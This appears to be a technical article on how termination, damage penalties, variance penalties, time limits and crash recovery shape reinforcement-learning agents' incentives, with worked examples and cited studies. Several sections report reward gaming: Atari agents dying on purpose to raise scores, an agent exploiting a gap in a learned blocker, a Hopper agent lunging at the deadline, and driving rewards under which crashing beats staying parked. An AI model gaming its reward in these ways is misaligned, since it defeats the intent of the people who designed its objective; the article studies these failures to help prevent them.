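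In the running example, suppose a program estimates the hazard from 1,000 steps and uses that estimate to calculate the value under termination. The result will typically be off by about 8, compared with a standard deviation of 28.7 for a single return. It will also be about 1.3 too high on average, because underestimating the hazard raises the calculated value more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With 10,000 steps, the typical error falls to 2.5 and the bias to 0.12. Mannor and colleagues likewise find that the bias is usually much smaller than the random error, so correcting it achieves little.

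With termination and a constant learning rate of α = 0.1, the critic's estimate keeps fluctuating around 50.25, with a standard deviation of 7.9. With α = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to 2.5, but the critic takes about ten times as many updates to get close to the right value. With a penalty of 1 and no termination, the standard deviation at α = 0.1 is only 0.22.

One-step targets can have little noise and still be badly wrong. After the ten averaged updates described earlier, the critic's estimate of the loss from termination is only 9.1, so the targets have a standard deviation of 0.9. That standard deviation grows more than fivefold as the value estimate approaches 50.25. In this case, the noise is low early in training because the value estimate is biased. With a fixed penalty of 49.75, the targets have their full standard deviation of 4.95 from the first update.

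Neural networks add errors that more data may not remove. For example, the critic that Honda and colleagues trained smoothed over the drop in value before collisions.

Noise can also affect an actor when the penalty for damage is small. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyse a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the last state gives a reward of 0. The actor learns from complete returns without a critic, so a failure on the ninth step also makes it less likely to repeat the eight correct actions that came before.

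If the actor chooses each action half the time and γ is 0.99, the formula from So and colleagues gives a variance in the actor's update of 1.0 for a chain of two states, 3.1 for five and 7.0 for ten, even though the penalty for failure is the same in each chain. They note that higher variance forces the trainer to use a lower learning rate, so an agent that practises all chains equally will learn the longest one most slowly. They suggest practising each chain in proportion to its variance. An accurate critic would also help, because the TD errors for the earlier, correct actions would then not depend on the later failure.

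### Estimating the variance

In practice, neither the hazard nor the price is known in advance, so a program has to estimate the variance of the return from experience. Sobel showed in 1982, in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, how to do this through the mean squared return, M. In the running example with termination,

M = 1 + 2γ(1 − p)V + γ²(1 − p)M,

which gives M = 3,350. Subtracting the squared mean, 50.25² = 2,525, leaves a variance of 825, the square of 28.7.

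For undiscounted episodes, *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) derives equations for the mean and variance of the return by omitting transitions into the terminal state. At a hazard of 0.01, these equations give a mean return of 100 and a standard deviation of 99.5. Sherstan and colleagues point out that the paper's learning method can update its estimates only after an episode ends.

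The method that Sherstan and colleagues propose learns the variance directly, one step at a time. It uses two learners. One estimates the value in the usual way, and the other treats the squared TD error as its reward and γ² as its discount factor:

W(s) = average of δ² + γ²W(s′), with W(s′) = 0 after termination.

This works because the difference between the actual return and its expected value is the current TD error plus γ times the same difference one step later. With a correct critic, these two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. In the running example, the average squared TD error is 4.95², or 24.5, and dividing it by 1 − γ²(1 − p) = 0.0297 again gives 825.

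Estimating the variance through the mean squared return, M, is less reliable because it subtracts one large number from another. If the critic has reached 50.25 but the estimate of M has reached only 2,000, the estimated variance is 2,000 − 50.25², or about −525. Sherstan and colleagues saw this in a chain of four states with random rewards. When the value learner's learning rate was ten times the other learner's, the older method's variance estimate fell well below zero, while the direct estimate approached the correct value smoothly. The two methods performed similarly when the learning rates were equal.

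The direct method was far more accurate in a random walk over 30 states, where the program could only approximate the values. Bennett (2021), in *Estimating Variance of Returns using Temporal Difference Methods*, explains that noise and other errors disproportionately affect the mean squared return, which makes it a poor quantity to learn.

Neither method can correct for a bad critic. If the critic's value in the running example stays 20% too high, the direct method gives a variance of about 1,190 and the older one about 380, compared with the true 825. This matches what Sherstan and colleagues found when they deliberately added errors to the values. The direct estimates tended to be too high, while the older method's stayed about the same or became too low. The direct estimates still had the smaller overall error because they fluctuated less.

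### Penalising variance

Once a program can estimate the variance, it can discourage the agent from choosing unpredictable policies. Variance-penalised methods maximise

mean return − β × variance of the return,

where β is a positive weight chosen by the trainer. This differs from a damage penalty, which lowers the mean return. The variance term discourages good surprises as well as bad ones.

With β = 0.01, the policy's value in the running example falls from 50.25 to 42.0 if damage ends the episode, and to 37.9 if damage instead incurs a penalty of 49.75 and the episode continues. The two designs are therefore equivalent to an ordinary agent but not to one that avoids variance. The choice of β also depends on the reward scale. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the mean by ten but the variance by a hundred, so the trainer has to divide β by ten to keep the same preferences.

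A variance penalty can lead to odd choices when the reward is large. In the earlier choice between a safe routine worth 100 and a risky one that earns x per step, with termination at damage, the risky routine has a mean return of 50.25x and a variance of 825x². At β = 0.001, the agent prefers the risky routine when x is between about 2.06 and 59. Above 59 it prefers the safe routine, even though the risky one has a much higher mean return. At β = 0.01, it prefers the safe routine for every value of x.

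Finding the best policy is also harder than in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) explains that an agent cannot in general solve the problem by working backwards from the best decision in each later state. The best action can depend on the reward collected so far, because the same gamble might increase the variance after a lucky start but reduce it after an unlucky one. Some versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

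Practical methods therefore look for a good policy rather than a provably best one. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) trains a second critic to estimate the variance, using a recursion with γ² as the discount factor. This adds another network whose estimates can be wrong and another learning rate to tune.

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second critic with simpler measures of how much the value estimates vary. One measure tracks how far each estimate has moved around its running average during training. The other measures how much the estimates differ across ten copies of the value table, each trained on a random half of the experience.

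They tested both measures in a puddle world, a 12 × 12 grid with a goal worth 50 and a frozen area in the middle. Rewards in the frozen area were random but averaged the same as elsewhere, so an ordinary agent had no reason to go around it. With the running-average measure and β = 0.1, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to about 500, while the mean return stayed between 35 and 40. In a continuous version of the task, where the critic could only approximate the values, both measures reduced the variance by 40% to 50%.

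This is good evidence that the penalty can steer an agent away from randomness, but the frozen area differs from damage in that it doesn't lower the reward on average. Damage usually does, so an ordinary agent already has some reason to avoid it. The measures are also only proxies for the variance of the return. Panda and colleagues prove that learning converges as long as the measure stays within fixed limits, even if it is inaccurate, so convergence doesn't guarantee that the agent has reduced the true variance.

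In their second test, the agent adjusted the heater current and voltage in a simulation of a superconducting-wire factory, based on data from a real production line. With the running-average measure and β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the return fell from 6.78 to 2.52, but the wire's average current capacity also fell, from 339.7 to 318.3 amperes. Increasing β to 1 raised the standard deviation to 4.16, as the penalty outweighed the reward and the agent settled into nearly constant actions.

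The measure based on ten copies was less reliable. At β = 0.01, it increased the standard deviation from 4.48 to 5.55. Panda and colleagues explain that disagreement between the copies mainly reflects a lack of data, but most of the variation in this task came from random noise in the process.

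## When an agent accepts damage for reward, and when it stops trying

The rule for when an agent will risk ending an episode also applies to penalties. Compared with the best safer alternative, the agent takes a risk when

extra reward > added probability of damage × price of damage.

As before, the price is γV for termination, c for a penalty, and the sum of the two for both.

Suppose a robot can pick up an object worth 5, but reaching it always causes an injury with a penalty of 1. If the episode continues after the injury, the robot gains 5 and loses 1, so it takes the object. It would do so even if the object came 160 steps after the injury, because 5 × 0.99¹⁶⁰ is still slightly more than 1. If a new object keeps appearing in the same place, the robot injures itself every time. A safe detour changes this only if it is short. A detour that delays the object by 22 steps reduces its value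 to 4.01, slightly more than the 4 the robot gets by accepting the injury. With a delay of 23 steps, the robot does better by accepting the injury.

A penalty above 5 would stop this. Ending the episode at the injury would also stop it, as long as the robot has plenty of reward ahead of it. In the running example, the robot would lose 99 in future reward, so it would leave the object alone unless the chance of injury were below about 5%.

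Termination fails to deter damage when little reward remains. With ten steps left at a reward of 1 each, the agent loses 9.47 in discounted reward if the episode ends. A bonus of 20 is then worth taking even if doing so is certain to end the episode. Termination alone deters the agent from taking this bonus only when at least 23 steps remain. With ten steps left, the trainer would have to add a penalty of more than 10.53 to deter it.

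### How large a penalty has to be

A trainer who wants to rule out damage needs a penalty that no reward can outweigh. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that such a penalty exists for a broad class of deterministic tasks and give a formula for one that is large enough.

The formula depends on when failure becomes unavoidable, which can be well before it happens. Once a robot has driven off a shelf, for example, it cannot avoid hitting the floor. In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. The theorem assumes that once an agent leaves the kernel, it fails within at most T steps. The agent receives no more reward after it fails.

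To guarantee safety, the most that an agent can earn by leaving the kernel has to be less than the least it can earn by staying. This gives the threshold

c* = [R₁(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R₂ − R₃)/γ − V₀]/γᵀ,

where

- R₁ is the highest reward per step once failure is unavoidable;
- R₂ is the highest reward for any step that ends outside the kernel;
- R₃ is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it;
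- V₀ is the value of the worst state in the kernel under the best safe policy.

For any penalty above c*, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible. The formula for c* compares the best unsafe outcome with the worst safe one, so a smaller penalty is often enough.

Suppose the agent in the running example can stay on the shelf for a reward of 1 per step, or jump off for a single reward of 200. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100. The table shows how large the penalty for hitting the floor has to be if the fall itself gives no reward.

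| Further steps before impact, T | Threshold at γ = 0.99 | Threshold at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 211 |
| 10 | 112 | 605 |
| 100 | 276 | 7.9 million |

The threshold grows exponentially with the length of the fall because the agent discounts a penalty that arrives late. A short-sighted agent also puts less value on the reward it could earn by staying. An agent with γ = 0.999 would stay on the shelf without any penalty, since staying would be worth 1,000.

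A longer planning horizon does not always lower the threshold. In a continuous-time example by Massiani and colleagues, a robot gets −1 per unit of time on a shelf until it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while it is falling. If a fall lasts one unit of time, the threshold is 59 for a planning horizon of 0.2 units, 4.3 for a horizon of 2, and 5.4 for a horizon of 10. The threshold rises between 2 and 10 because the robot gives more weight to the negative rewards from crossing the shelf, which makes jumping off more attractive.

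Rewards for near-success can also raise the threshold. In another example, a simulated satellite has to reach a stable orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If only the stable orbit earns a reward, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite gets a reward of 1 whenever it is close to the right distance, it can collect reward while moving too fast to avoid failure, and the threshold rises to about 111. A trainer can lower the threshold by withholding reward in states where failure is unavoidable, or by applying the penalty as soon as the agent enters such a state.

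Above the threshold, raising the penalty doesn't change the best policy. A policy that never fails has the same return whether the penalty is 300 or 3 million, and a larger penalty only lowers the returns of policies that fail.

This argument assumes the task is deterministic. If damage is random and every useful policy has some chance of causing it, raising the penalty lowers the return of every useful policy until doing nothing is best. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in such cases. They also leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network estimates the values, because lowering the estimate for a dangerous state can also change the estimates for safe states nearby.

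### Driving rewards that make a crash worthwhile

In seven of nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, a car that crashes halfway through its journey has a higher estimated return than one that stays parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) report these estimates in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, but could estimate both returns for only nine.

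The table gives their estimates for four of the tasks, without discounting. In the first two, crashing beats staying parked.

| Task and assumed route length | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Finishes the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crossing an intersection, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 40 m | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

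(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value consistent with its final result.)

In the roundabout task, the collision penalty is only 10, about what the car earns in 0.2 seconds of driving. A car that crashes still gets 623.5 less reward than one that finishes, almost all of it from missing the second half of the route. But a parked car misses that reward too, along with the reward from the first half. When driving earns positive reward, cutting off further reward at a crash can make crashing worse than finishing, but only an explicit penalty can make crashing worse than never setting off.

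The other two reward functions rank the outcomes correctly but still reward driving when crashes are very frequent. At the intersection, finishing is worth 1.8 more than staying parked, and crashing is worth 9.1 less. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked if the car completes more than about five trips for each crash. On a 20-metre route, the break-even rate is one crash every 0.11 km. For the crowd task, it is one crash every 1.02 km, which Knox and colleagues estimate is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

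These rates depend on assumptions about route length and driving speed, and one of the seven reward functions that favour the crash was for a racing game. But errors in those assumptions are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. The audit covers research published by 2021, so it is weak evidence about current commercial systems. The problem persists in research, though, as the self-play driving agents from 2025 described earlier also get a higher return for crashing once on the way to the goal than for staying put.

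Low collision penalties may be a by-product of how researchers choose rewards. Knox and colleagues learned how eight of the reward functions were designed. In every case, the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved satisfactorily. A penalty large enough to reflect the real harm of a crash might have kept an untrained agent from driving at all, and the researchers would then probably have lowered it.

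### Lives traded for points

Some Atari agents have learned to die because dying raises their score. Their rewards are positive, unlike those of agents that try to end an episode to escape negative rewards.

In Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while a coyote chases them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that earlier researchers had found in the game. If the agent dies at a particular moment on the first level, it can replay part of that level, where it scores more than it could on the second. The second level takes a long time to master, so at this stage of training the agent gives up little by losing a life. A policy that plays both levels well would score more, but the agent would have to go through a long period of low scores to learn it.

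Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent all deaths on the first level. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked dangerous actions, and a neural network then learned to imitate those decisions. The first version worked until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, which the network did not classify as dangerous, and its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without blocking. Correcting errors in the network's training data reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without blocking.

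Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found a similar exploit in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. The agent waits until an enemy is next to it and then jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies, which gives the agent enough points to earn an extra life. The agent ends up with as many lives as before and a higher score, so it keeps repeating the trick.

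The Q\*bert agent was trained with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network's weights and combines the versions that score highest. This method has no critic and no discounting, so a mistaken value estimate can't explain the behaviour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues made each training episode cover all of the agent's lives so that it could learn strategies spanning several of them. Losing a life therefore doesn't lower the agent's score if it immediately earns the life back.

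### When the agent stops trying

If the penalty is too high, the agent may stop doing the task. Suppose it can either work for a reward of 1 per step, with a hazard p of damage at each step, or stand still with no reward and no risk. If damage brings a penalty c and the episode continues, working earns 1 − pc per step on average, so the agent stops working once c exceeds 1/p. With a hazard of 0.01, it stops when the penalty exceeds 100.

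With termination alone, working is always worth more than standing still, however high the hazard, if all the rewards for working are positive and standing still earns nothing. An alive bonus changes this, as shown earlier, because it rewards the agent for standing still.

A penalty that suits a skilled agent can make an unskilled one stop trying. With a penalty of 50, an agent with a hazard of 0.01 earns 0.5 per step on average by working. An unskilled agent with a hazard of 0.1 loses 4 per step on average, so it does better by standing still. It then gets no practice, so its hazard never falls. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low collision penalty and raising it to its intended value as the agent improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well.

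A dangerous skill can be hard to learn, as in Pommerman, a video game based on Bomberman. Up to four players move around a grid and place bombs, which explode ten steps later. A player needs bombs to clear wooden walls and kill opponents, but its own bombs can easily kill it. *Pommerman* (2018), which introduced the game as a research benchmark, notes that placing bombs is strongly correlated with losing, even though a player must use them well to win.

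*On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019) reports how likely an agent is to kill itself if it moves at random after placing a bomb. The chance is about 40% from a typical starting position and 16% even in the middle of an empty board. In one narrow corridor, only one of about two million sequences of moves is safe. An agent that has to place eight bombs to reach its opponents, with a 40% risk each time, would survive all eight less than 2% of the time.

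In their training setup, destroying a piece of wood earned 0.01 and losing the game carried a penalty of 1. For a beginner, a bomb that destroys one piece therefore earns 0.01 but brings an expected penalty of about 0.4. The larger rewards, for killing opponents and winning, come only after the agent has survived several bombs. Placing no bombs is the better policy until the agent learns to escape them, but it can't learn that without placing some.

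Gao and colleagues trained a PPO agent against opponents that never moved, and it won none of 400,000 games. When they added a program that blocked moves certain to lead to death, the agent learned to win. The penalty for losing was the same in both cases, but the program reduced the risk of dying, which made bombs worth using.

An agent can stop trying even when it starts from a competent policy. In *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019) first trained a network to imitate a simple rule-based player that uses bombs. They then trained two copies with PPO for 100,000 games each. The copy trained without further help learned not to place bombs, and the researchers named it "Cautious". The other copy faced gradually harder opponents and had a filter that sometimes replaced suicidal moves. Its reward also counted a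 draw with both enemies alive as a loss, which removed the benefit of merely surviving. Because the researchers made these changes together, the comparison doesn't show which mattered most.

Passive play can also win games. *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) points out that an agent gets a positive reward when its opponent blows itself up, whatever the agent was doing. *Skynet* (2019), which describes an agent built for a Pommerman competition, reports that an agent without bombs can beat the standard rule-based player by trapping it next to its own bomb. Some of these agents had therefore found a good strategy against a weak opponent, and the risk of damage was not the only reason they avoided bombs.

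### A gap between recklessness and passivity

There may be no penalty that makes the agent work carefully. Suppose the agent can work fast for a reward of 2 per step with a hazard of 0.01, work carefully for a reward of 1 per step with a lower hazard, or stand still for no reward, and that the episode continues after damage. The penalty must be high enough to make careful work better than fast work, but low enough to keep it better than standing still.

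| Hazard of careful work | Penalties for which careful work is best |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 to 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 111 to 1,000 |
| 0.004 | 167 to 250 |
| 0.005 | none |

If being careful halves both the reward and the hazard, the agent switches directly from fast work to standing still at a penalty of 200. A finer search over penalties won't get the agent to work carefully. The trainer has to give it a safer way to do the task or more reward for doing it carefully.

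Experiments in SafeLife, a set of grid-world tasks, showed a similarly abrupt change. Patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, and the agent should do its job without disturbing certain patterns. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes training agents with a range of penalties for such side effects. When the job was to remove patterns, penalties below about 0.35 made little difference to either safety or performance. Above that, performance fell quickly, but side effects dropped to nearly zero only at still higher penalties, so agents trained with penalties in between did badly on both.

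The break-even rule explains a sudden switch to inactivity, but not the range of penalties in which agents did worse at the job without becoming safer. At any penalty, such a policy earns less reward than one of the alternatives, so those agents had probably not found the best policy for their reward.

Agents did worse on the other two SafeLife tasks. When they had to create patterns, every agent scored below zero on a combined measure of performance and safety, and an agent that did nothing would have scored higher. When they had to reach an exit, larger penalties reduced side effects but did not eliminate them. The agents could have walked through a robust area instead of a fragile one, but none reliably learned to do so. Penalising damage does not necessarily make it easier for an agent to recognise what causes the damage.

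### Larger penalties, constraints and learned fear

Raising the penalty is the simplest remedy for an agent that accepts too much damage. Saunders and colleagues tested extreme penalties in two games. In Pong, where a catastrophe meant the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen, they set the penalty 46 points above the highest return the agent could otherwise get. In Road Runner, they set it 15,000 points above. By the break-even rule, no reward could then justify an action that was certain to cause a catastrophe. Catastrophes became much rarer but did not stop in either game.

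The explanation, at least in Pong, is that the network forgot. As an agent gets better at avoiding damage, its recent experience contains fewer examples of damage, and updates based on other situations can overwrite what it learned. Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent attempted catastrophic actions that a second network then blocked. The agent made 0.012 attempts per episode while it was still learning, 0.003 when they stopped its learning, and none when they also made it always choose its most likely action. Always choosing the most likely action while learning continued did not lower the rate. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

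A larger penalty does not prevent forgetting, and it makes value estimates noisier when damage is random. Massiani and colleagues therefore suggest using the smallest sufficient penalty, even though their theorem also holds for any larger one.

A trainer who does not know the right penalty can set a limit on damage and let the program adjust the penalty. In this role the penalty is called a multiplier. After each batch of experience, the program updates it by the rule

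new c = c + η × (observed damage rate − permitted damage rate),

where η is a small step size and c cannot fall below zero. The penalty rises while the agent causes too much damage and falls when it causes less than the limit. If the penalty rises so high that the agent stops working, damage stops too, and the penalty comes back down. A fixed penalty can't correct itself in this way.

Adjusting the penalty during training may never produce a policy that meets the limit exactly. Suppose the agent can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with a 0.01 chance of damage, and the permitted damage rate is 0.004 per step. The agent always takes the risk when the penalty is below 100, which exceeds the limit, and never takes it when the penalty is above 100. As a result, the penalty hovers around 100 and the agent switches back and forth. On average the agent may take the risk 40% of the time, which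 meets the limit, but the final policy may be too risky or too cautious.

Massiani and colleagues explain why this happens. When the limit allows some damage, the best policy may have to choose at random between a safe action and a risky one. At the right penalty the two actions have equal value, so the agent has no reason to choose them in the proportion the best policy requires. Constrained methods do not always do better in practice, though. They also cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which ordinary penalties outperformed an established constrained algorithm.

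Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, address forgetting directly. They train a second network, the fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe will happen within the next k steps. It learns from two stores of past states, one holding the states that came shortly before a catastrophe and the other holding safe states. Each training batch draws half its examples from each store, so the fear model keeps seeing danger even when the agent has not met any for a long time. The agent's learning target then becomes

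r + γ max Q(s′, a) − λF(s′),

where max Q(s′, a) is the highest estimated action value in the next state, F(s′) is the fear model's output between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The agent thus receives a penalty for approaching danger, before any damage occurs. The warning has to come early enough for the agent to avoid the damage. In a pole-balancing task, a model that predicted danger five steps ahead sometimes failed because the pole was already bound to fall when the warning came. Predicting 20 steps ahead worked better. Lipton and colleagues also showed an agent without a fear model its past catastrophes more often, and found no improvement.

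In the simplest test of the fear model, the agent moves on a hill where the reward increases with height, but going too far over the top ends the episode. An agent using an ordinary deep Q-network learned to stay back from the edge, but later lost that behaviour and went over again. With the fear model, every agent stopped falling within 14 episodes.

Like any penalty, fear can make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses this way when rewards are between 0 and 1. If the best policy is in a danger state with probability at most ε, an agent that learns the best policy under an accurate fear model loses at most λε in average reward per step. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.04 per step, or 4 out of a return of 100 in the running example. If the best policy is in a danger state 5% of the time, the limit rises to 2 per step. This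 is more than the largest possible reward, so the theorem no longer rules out an agent that does nothing.

The fear penalty can also be too weak to deter the agent. Lipton and colleagues treated every lost life as a catastrophe in three Atari games. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model scored more and died less often than the ordinary agent. In Freeway, it learned to cross the road, while the ordinary agent scored nothing. In Seaquest, it scored more but died about as often, and the researchers suggest it may have been accepting deaths in exchange for points. They had set λ to 0.5 and the warning period to five steps, so fear subtracted at most about 3 from the return for each death. Dying was still worthwhile if it brought more than that penalty plus whatever the lost life would have earned.

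## Whether a stop is recorded as final, temporary or recoverable

When training stops at some event, the program can record the stop as final, with the learning target r, or as temporary, with the target r + γV(s′). If the robot has to recover before it can go on, the program can also record the stop as recoverable, with the target r + γᴸV(s″), where s″ is the state after recovery and L is the number of steps until the agent acts again.

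### Time limits

Trainers often stop episodes after a fixed number of steps so that the agent practises in more varied situations. If the program records the time limit as a termination, the target on that step drops to r, even though nothing has happened to the robot. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent without a clock can't predict these stops, so they look random to it. In the running example without damage, the true value is 100. With a 200-step limit recorded as a termination, one target in every 200 is 1 instead of 1 + 0.99V, and the estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) = 66.9. A limit of 1,000 steps gives 91.0, the same as a hazard of 0.001.

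This error also depends on the agent's policy, because the agent times out in a state only if it is there when the limit is reached. How dangerous a state appears therefore changes as the policy changes, which is a problem for algorithms that learn from a store of old experience. Pardo and colleagues tested this in a grid world with a 200-step limit. Performance fell quickly as the store grew when the program treated timeouts as endings, but the size of the store made almost no difference when the program used the value of the next state at each timeout.

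Another of their grid worlds has one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and every episode stops after three steps. An agent that treated the timeout as an ending and could not see the remaining time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time. A second agent, which could see the remaining time, stayed put in those cases. A third, which bootstrapped at the timeout, learned to go for the more valuable goal. The third agent's behaviour is correct if the deadline exists only in training. If the task really lasts three steps, the agent should take the remaining time into account, as the second one did.

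The same distinction appeared in Hopper, the one-legged robot. With bootstrapping at the time limit, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. An agent that was told it had exactly 300 steps learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance and left it falling. The fall did not reduce its return because there was no future reward to lose.

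Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) confirmed in *Learning to Locomote* that bootstrapping at time limits helps, using a different algorithm, TD3, and ten runs per task. The gains were largest for the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often.

Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping after any stop that the environment did not cause. Damage is harder to classify because a robot's fall is an event in the environment, but whether more reward follows depends on whether the robot gets up or someone lifts it back onto its feet.

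### Stops that cost time

Some robots train without a person to reset them. One policy does the task, and a second returns the robot to a state from which it can try again. *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) analyses what the program should record when it switches between the two. If it records each switch as a termination, the value of a state depends on how often switches happen there. That frequency depends on the reset policy and the switching rule, so the learning targets shift even if the task policy stays the same.

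Patil and colleagues' rule switches more often where the agent is already good at reaching its goal, to save time for practice elsewhere. Recording each switch as terminal would therefore leave future reward out of the value estimates for the states the agent handles best. They instead bootstrap at every switch, and report that this greatly improves performance.

Ignoring the switch is reasonable when the robot could have carried on with its task. A robot that has just crashed can't, and the time it spends recovering is a real loss. Suppose damage in the running example has a hazard of 0.01 and is followed by 38 steps of recovery without reward. The true value is then

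V = 1 + 0.99(0.99V + 0.01 × 0.99³⁸V), so V = 76.1.

The table compares this with the values from the other two updates. The last column applies to the earlier choice between a safe routine that earns 1 per step and a risky one that earns x with a 0.01 chance of damage.

| How the program records damage | Value | Price of damage | The agent takes the risk if x exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 50.25 | 49.75 | 1.99 |
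| Temporary | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Recoverable after 38 steps | 76.1 | 23.9 | 1.31 |

If a robot recovers in 38 steps, the terminal update makes the agent too cautious, while the temporary update makes it take too much risk.

### A racing car that recovers from crashes

Honda and colleagues faced this problem when they trained a one-tenth-scale racing car to practise without human help. The learned policy drives until the car hits a wall, and then a fixed controller steers it clear at no more than 1 metre per second. The learned policy resumes once the car has been clear of obstacles for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds.

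The reward on each step is the car's speed as a fraction of 10 metres per second, and a collision brings a penalty of ten times that amount. At 3 metres per second, the speed limit on the smaller courses, the car earns 0.3 per step and the penalty for a crash is 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving steadily at that speed has a value of 30. Treating a crash as terminal in the update therefore removes another 0.99 × 30 = 29.7, almost ten times the penalty the designers chose.

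Part of that loss is justified, because the car receives no reward while it recovers. Recovery took an average of 38 steps on the simulated version of the laboratory track, so the value that remains after a crash is 0.99³⁹ × 30 = 20.3. The lost time accounts for the other 9.4. The terminal update wrongly removes the 20.3 as well, and this is the hidden collision penalty.

This hidden penalty grows as recovery gets faster, so improving the recovery controller makes the terminal update less accurate. The update always removes 29.7, but a car that recovers in 10 steps loses only 2.8, which leaves a hidden penalty of 26.9. If recovery takes 300 steps, the car loses 28.2 and the hidden penalty is only 1.5.

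The ReBound method treats the crash and the recovery as a single long step. Its target is r + γᴸV(s″), where L is 1 plus the number of recovery steps. The reward during recovery is zero because the driving policy would otherwise receive a negative reward whenever the recovery controller reversed the car.

### Comparing the three updates

Honda and colleagues compared the updates using TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model of the car, plans three steps ahead and uses a critic to estimate the value of everything after that. Their "timeout" version bootstraps from the state after recovery but discounts it by only one step, as if recovery were instantaneous. ReBound also uses reward centering, so they tested its two components separately.

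The table gives the average return on three simulated courses and, in brackets, the share of test drives that ended in a collision. Each figure covers five training runs and ten test drives per run. A test drive lasted 500 steps or until the first collision.

| Update | LabTrack-Sim | MoscowRaceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 52.9 (0.70) | 136.3 (0.87) | 161.9 (0.73) |
| Timeout | 11.1 (1.00) | 84.5 (1.00) | 52.7 (1.00) |
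| ReBound | 139.7 (0.03) | 234.8 (0.30) | 220.7 (0.33) |
| Recovery-aware, no centering | 47.4 (0.50) | 130.6 (0.97) | 83.9 (0.93) |
| Terminal, with centering | 18.2 (0.23) | 110.7 (0.73) | 118.9 (0.63) |

ReBound came close to the maximum reward on LabTrack-Sim, which is 150 for 500 steps at the speed limit. The timeout agents crashed in every test. Because recovery is counted as instantaneous, a crash at full speed reduces their reward only by the explicit penalty of 3, which they can earn back in ten steps.

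ReBound agents also needed the recovery controller less during training. It was active for 10% to 22% of their driving time, compared with 22% to 39% for the terminal agents.

The test drives ended at the first collision, as the terminal target assumes. If the terminal agents had fully optimised that target, they should have done well in these tests. ReBound's better scores therefore suggest that its target was easier to learn, as well as a better match for a car that recovers.

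### The part played by reward centering

Only ReBound centres its rewards, so the three main agents differ in more than how they treat a crash. Without centering, the recovery-aware update scored below the terminal one on all three courses, although the gap was small on two. It beat the timeout update on all three, which is better evidence that the program should count the time spent recovering. Honda and colleagues did not test the timeout update with centering.

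The recovery-aware update was unstable on its own. Its return on LabTrack-Sim rose substantially during training and then declined. Centering is meant to prevent this kind of instability.

To centre rewards correctly here, the program has to subtract the discounted average reward for every step of a recovery. For a crash followed by 38 recovery steps, it subtracts (1 − 0.99³⁹)/0.01 = 32.4 times the average reward, compared with once for an ordinary step. All values then fall by the same amount, so the agent's preferences stay the same. The subtraction also makes the loss from recovery time explicit in the crash's learning target.

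Adding centering to the terminal update also changes the agent's incentives, as it does in any task where episodes end. On LabTrack-Sim, agents trained this way settled at only 0.59 metres per second. Their low scores therefore don't show what centering would do if the incentives stayed the same.

### What the critics learned

On the drives described earlier, the terminal critic smoothed out the drop in value before a crash. ReBound's critic, trained on the same data, followed its own target more closely. Honda and colleagues attribute this to the shape of that target, which dips only slightly at a collision, and say that ReBound is not in itself a more efficient learner.

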